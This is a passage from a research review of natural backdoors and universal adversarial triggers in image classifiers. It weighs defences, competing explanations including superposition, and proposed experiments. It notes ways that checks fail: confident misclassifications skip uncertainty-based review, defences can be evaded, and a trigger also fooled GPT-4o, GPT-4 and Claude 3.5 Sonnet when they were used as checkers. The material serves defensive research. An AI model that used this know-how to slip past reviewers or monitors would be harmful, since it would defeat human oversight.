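Keeping training pictures secret should help more when they are specialised, such as pictures of a factory's own parts, because it stops an attacker who can't get them elsewhere. It doesn't stop an attacker who has the model's weights, and it can fail if the company adapted a public network, because some of that network's features probably remain. Ge and colleagues present their fine-tuning results as evidence that adapted networks are vulnerable, but they fine-tuned on part of the original data. It would be more useful to test networks adapted to new, private pictures.

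### More varied data

Tao and colleagues suggest that making the dataset more diverse, for example by adding a much larger collection of unlabelled pictures, might reduce natural backdoors, but they didn't test this.

In principle, more varied training data should stop an attacker whose trigger is a feature that appears with a class only because of how the data was collected, such as a watermark or a backdrop. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained a network on images with swapped backgrounds, and it learned to rely less on the background. Varied data should not stop an attacker who copies a feature of the animal itself, such as an elephant's trunk, because varied images of elephants will still show trunks.

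The closest thing to a large-scale test comes from CLIP and similar models, which train on huge and varied collections from the web. *X-Transfer Attacks* used a pool of 64 such encoders to build a single perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 12 levels. On nine encoders outside that pool, it removed an average of 76% of their classification accuracy across eight image collections. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and the study didn't compare varied with narrow training data while keeping everything else equal. Bigger encoders trained on more data tended to be harder to fool, so scale may help, but it clearly doesn't make an attack impossible.

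### Checks outside the model

CleanSheet's volunteers nearly always named the object correctly in pictures with the trigger added. A reviewer who labels each picture independently and compares that label with the model's answer would therefore catch nearly every successful trigger of this kind, whether or not the attacker had the model's weights.

The reviewer's instructions matter a great deal, though. A reviewer asked whether the picture looks tampered with will pass most full-strength triggers, because more often than not the volunteers saw nothing abnormal. Sending only the model's uncertain answers to a person is no better, because the toaster sticker made its network 99% confident, and such a picture would never reach the reviewer. Reviewing everything works, but the model then saves little labour, so this defence suits rare, high-stakes decisions.

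Another model can do some of the checking. GPT-4o sometimes recognised Xu and colleagues' hen as an overlay, GPT-4 did so 10% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Those are older models, and nobody had asked them to look for tampering. The larger problem is that the same trigger also often fooled each of the three, and a second model helps little if one trigger can fool both.

The same reasoning applies to a second sensor, which none of these studies tested. A car that checks its camera's reading of a sign against a stored map of speed limits should be able to detect a misread stop sign, since a sticker on the sign doesn't alter the map. This check should stop even an attacker with full access to the camera's network, as long as the map is current and the car can handle a mismatch safely. A second camera with a similar network, trained on similar pictures, would probably misread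 the sign in the same way.

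## Are the exploited features really the robust ones?

CleanSheet's triggers worked on 97.5% of pictures against an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, but on only about 19% against an adversarially trained one. This counts against Ge and colleagues' explanation that the attack succeeds because of robust features. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that survive small pixel changes, so if the triggers consisted of such features, adversarially trained networks should have been no safer than ordinary ones.

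### Four explanations

Ge and colleagues think a trigger copies the parts that define the target class, such as an elephant's ears and trunk. Tao and colleagues suspect that triggers exploit low-level spurious features instead, such as the blue pixels that dominated some of their patches. Ilyas and colleagues' work on adversarial examples suggests a third possibility, that triggers exploit non-robust features.

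The newest explanation is about how networks store features. A layer describes each picture with a fixed number of values, and a network often needs more features than that. ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 values. It can store each feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the values, but only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so any more must overlap with existing ones. Researchers call this superposition.

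These explanations can all be true. A feature is spurious if it predicts a label without being part of what the label means, and robust if it survives small changes to the pixels, so a blue patch could be both. Superposition describes how a network stores its features, whether or not they are spurious or robust.

### Features that share neurons

When directions overlap, activating one feature also changes the network's reading of the others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, the reading of feature j is

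aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

The dot product vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two feature directions overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. Suppose fifty unrelated features each overlap with the trunk feature by 0.1. Activating each of them at a strength of 0.2 raises the trunk reading by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real trunk at full strength. Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so the errors stay small, but an attacker can activate many at once.

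Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this is why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The attacker changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. When a layer had as many values as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features.

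The data also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. When evidence for different classes occurred independently, networks with different random starting weights packed the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain classes regularly occurred together, the networks packed them almost identically, and 98% transferred. This could help explain why the three networks that Tao and colleagues trained on overlapping data all had blue triggers.

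The results for image classifiers are weaker. An attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", and Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to predict such side effects. When they squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two values, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten values, it was 0.16. Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without any artificial squeeze. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

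Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so for ResNet-18 they used sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. An attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351.

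Both teams computed a separate change for each input, so their results may not apply to reusable triggers. Democratic Training found that universal perturbations concentrate a network's activity in a few neurons, whereas Gorton and Lewis's attack activated more features. These findings don't contradict each other, because neurons and features are different, but they suggest that a reusable trigger may work differently.

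### What each explanation predicts

Some of these predictions come from the researchers, and others follow from the definitions.

| The trigger exploits | Looks like the target class | Transfers | Survives transformations | Works on adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, class-defining features | yes | yes | yes | at least as well as on ordinary ones |
| Low-level spurious features | rarely | yes, between networks trained on similar data | broad colours yes, fine textures less so | only if the features are also robust |
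| Non-robust features | no | yes, because networks share many of them | those used in training | poorly |
| Overlap between stored features | no | yes, if the networks pack features alike | no clear prediction | poorly |

The triggers' appearance gives mixed evidence on whether they use robust features. CleanSheet's triggers show traces of the target class. Tao and colleagues' transformer trigger does too, but their ResNet trigger looks random.

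A perturbation can also resemble an object without exploiting a robust feature. The universal perturbations in which Park and colleagues found birds and cats' heads stayed within a strict ℓ2 limit. A robust bird score should mostly withstand any change within that limit, whatever the change looks like. If a faint bird shape makes the network classify most pictures as birds, its bird score isn't robust at that limit.

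Transfer between networks can't settle the question, because all four explanations allow for it. It does count against the idea that patterns people can recognise must be shared by more networks. Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred less well than their noise-like single-image ones, both to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16. However, they built each perturbation on one network, whereas CleanSheet uses four surrogates, which should favour shared patterns.

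Whether a perturbation survives transformations depends heavily on how the attacker searches for it. According to *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), standard universal perturbations often stop working after a picture is rotated, shifted or brightened. Perturbations optimised to withstand such changes kept working and were about equally faint. They succeeded at least 65% of the time when transferred between Inception and MobileNet networks, and at least 32% when transferred to or from a vision transformer. CleanSheet's search doesn't simulate printing, so its 68% success on photographed prints is mild evidence that its triggers use fairly coarse features.

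### Separating features from quirks

A trigger might exploit a blind spot in one network rather than a real feature. Crawford and colleagues call such attacks adversarial bugs and contrast them with attacks on data features, which are signals that correlate with the label in the dataset. The researchers use two tests to tell the two kinds of attack apart.

The generalisation test is the mislabelling experiment described earlier, in which a new network learned about real pictures when trained on ordinary attacks, but not when trained on attacks designed to fool a single network.

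The invariance test relies on the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network saw during training, which should have taught it to use features that survive them. Crawford and colleagues attacked test pictures by shifting each pixel value by up to 16 levels, then applied the same random changes to the results. Ordinary attacks still produced the target label 95.1% of the time. Attacks designed not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the pictures they altered went back to their correct label.

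To measure a single attack, they compared the average answer of four sibling networks before and after it:

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

Here f̃ is the siblings' average list of probabilities, x is the original picture and x′ is the attacked one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical, and ρ is the average distance between clean pictures of the two classes. Suppose an attack makes the original network classify a cat as a dog. A score near 1 means that the siblings' answers changed as much as if the picture had been replaced with a photograph of a real dog. A score near 0 means that they barely changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of the original network.

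The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1.

| Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 levels | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 levels | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 levels | not reported | 3.5% |

Very small attacks thus often exploit quirks, while larger ones nearly always exploit data features. The second column includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't mean that adversarial training creates quirks. At 5 levels, the adversarially trained network still classified 78.8% of pictures correctly. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against both kinds of attack.

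The two weaknesses can be treated separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3 levels, it reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%, but left the network's data features as easy to manipulate as before.

Crawford and colleagues didn't test triggers. But a trigger that works on thousands of pictures and on dozens of unfamiliar networks is very unlikely to be a quirk, so CleanSheet's triggers almost certainly use data features. Data features can be robust or non-robust, so we still don't know whether the triggers use robust ones.

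The generalisation test wouldn't settle this question either. In Park and colleagues' version of the test, accuracy on real pictures fell from 74.5% to 21.8% when each perturbation had to work for 32 pictures instead of one, so a fixed trigger would probably score badly whatever features it used.

### Why the triggers fail on adversarially trained networks

CleanSheet's triggers are probably large enough to affect robust features, but they seem to target other features instead. Crawford and colleagues estimated how large a change has to be before it manipulates a network's data features. The average was about 3 levels per pixel value for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 13 for an adversarially trained one. CleanSheet doesn't limit the size of its triggers, and most volunteers could see them. The comparison is rough, because a reusable trigger has to be larger than a change made for one picture.

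Ge and colleagues could reply that all their surrogates had ordinary training. The search uses whatever misleads those surrogates, so it could easily combine a robust trunk-like shape with brittle patterns. On an adversarially trained target, the brittle patterns would stop working, and the rest would often be too weak to mislead the network. The remaining 19% is consistent with this reply, since a trigger with no effect would score about 1% on a network with 100 classes.

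The differences between the seven adversarially trained networks also suggest that the triggers don't use only non-robust features. If they did, they should have done worst on the networks that best resist ordinary attacks. Among six of the seven, they tended to do better on the more resistant networks. Success averaged 6% on a network whose developers reported 28.5% accuracy under attack, and 27% to 28% on two networks with 36.9% and 34.6%. The seventh network doesn't fit this pattern, because success was only 11% even though its accuracy under attack is listed as 49.5%. That listing may be an error, since the same design trained by the same method with extra data is listed at only 36.9%. Seven networks are too few to prove much, especially as the more resistant ones also tended to be more accurate on clean pictures.

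Another reply is that adversarial training makes a network respond less to any faint evidence, robust or not. This reply works only if the trigger loses more of its effect than the object does. In the earlier example, the trigger is worth 8 logits, the gap averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the trigger flips 98% of pictures. If adversarial training halves all three numbers, the trigger still flips 98%. If it halves the gap and standard deviation but cuts the trigger to 2 logits, the trigger flips only 25%. Adversarial training could well have this uneven effect, since a small change can imitate faint evidence more easily than it can imitate an entire bus. But full-strength CleanSheet triggers are far from faint, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

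Ge and colleagues could also reply that by "robust" they meant class-defining rather than resistant to pixel changes. That would remove the contradiction in terms, but it wouldn't explain the result. An adversarially trained network also has to recognise elephants, so a trigger made of elephant parts should still count as evidence of an elephant.

The first reply seems the strongest. CleanSheet's triggers probably mix robust and non-robust features, and the non-robust ones seem to account for much of the triggers' effect on ordinary networks.

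### The experiment that would help most

The obvious test is to run CleanSheet twice, once with ordinary surrogates and once with adversarially trained surrogates of the same architectures, then test both sets of triggers on new networks of both kinds. The triggers would need to have the same area, overall strength and target classes. CleanSheet as published doesn't allow this matching, because it adjusts the weight given to the trigger's size to keep the success rate on the surrogates above 99%. Adversarially trained surrogates would presumably need larger triggers, which could then succeed more often just because they are larger.

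*Defense That Attacks* comes closest to this design. It used four surrogates and eight targets of each kind, and changed each pixel value in 2,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels. The figures are the targets' average accuracy after the attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

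Like CleanSheet, attacks from ordinary surrogates did worse on adversarially trained targets. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates did better on both kinds of target, as one would expect if all the networks shared some robust features. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where the attacks that transferred best came from a network trained to resist universal perturbations. When these attacks could change pixel values by up to 30 levels, they often showed traits of the target class.

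Both papers altered each picture separately, however, as did Springer and colleagues when they used slightly robust surrogates to force chosen answers.

Suppose the triggers were matched, and those from adversarially trained surrogates worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, while those from ordinary surrogates worked only on ordinary targets. Then robust features would be exploitable, but CleanSheet's published triggers would owe most of their success to non-robust features. If both sets failed on adversarially trained targets, the likelier explanation would be that such networks give little weight to small pieces of evidence of any kind. If both sets worked equally well on both kinds of target, Ge and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible, and the 19% would need another cause.

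Recording every logit, not just the final answer, would also test the superposition account, which predicts side effects on particular other classes. Researchers would still need target networks trained on a separately collected set of photographs to find out whether the features are spurious.

### When is a learned feature a vulnerability?

Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the network had learned something wrong. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the data alone can't show this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged, so every altered picture was still correctly labelled as a cat. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained network towards "cat".

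They compare this with deer in CIFAR-10. Nobody planted the antlers in that dataset, yet adding antlers to pictures of other animals makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. A defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as the fact that cats don't usually wear hats, to call the hats an attack and the antlers a feature.

Defences against planted backdoors rely on assumptions about the trigger or the poisoned pictures. Some assume that poisoned pictures form a separate group inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned pictures lower accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can design a trigger that violates it.

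Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average output on examples with the feature after training on k other examples that have it. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, their method may flag the natural one instead. They accept this because the natural feature would also make a better trigger. The method then removes the flagged pictures from the training set, which makes sense for a planted red square, but if the flagged feature were a natural one such as antlers, it would remove pictures of deer.

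Whether a feature is a vulnerability or correctly learned depends on what answer people want. Antlers are good evidence for "deer", and a network that ignored them would classify images less accurately. But it is a mistake to answer "deer" when the antlers have been added to a clearly visible horse. Tao and colleagues use the same criterion in their definition of a backdoor, which requires that a person would still give the original answer.

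Robustness doesn't determine whether a feature is a good reason for a prediction. For example, a watermark can be robust even though it is a bad reason to answer "carton", and a faint texture that is part of what an animal looks like can be non-robust.

A developer would want the network to ignore the watermark, but to keep using antlers and give them less weight when the rest of the picture shows a horse. Model hardening may partly achieve the second goal. It made Tao and colleagues' patches much less effective with little loss of accuracy, so either the network hadn't relied much on those features, or it had kept them and learned when to give them less weight.
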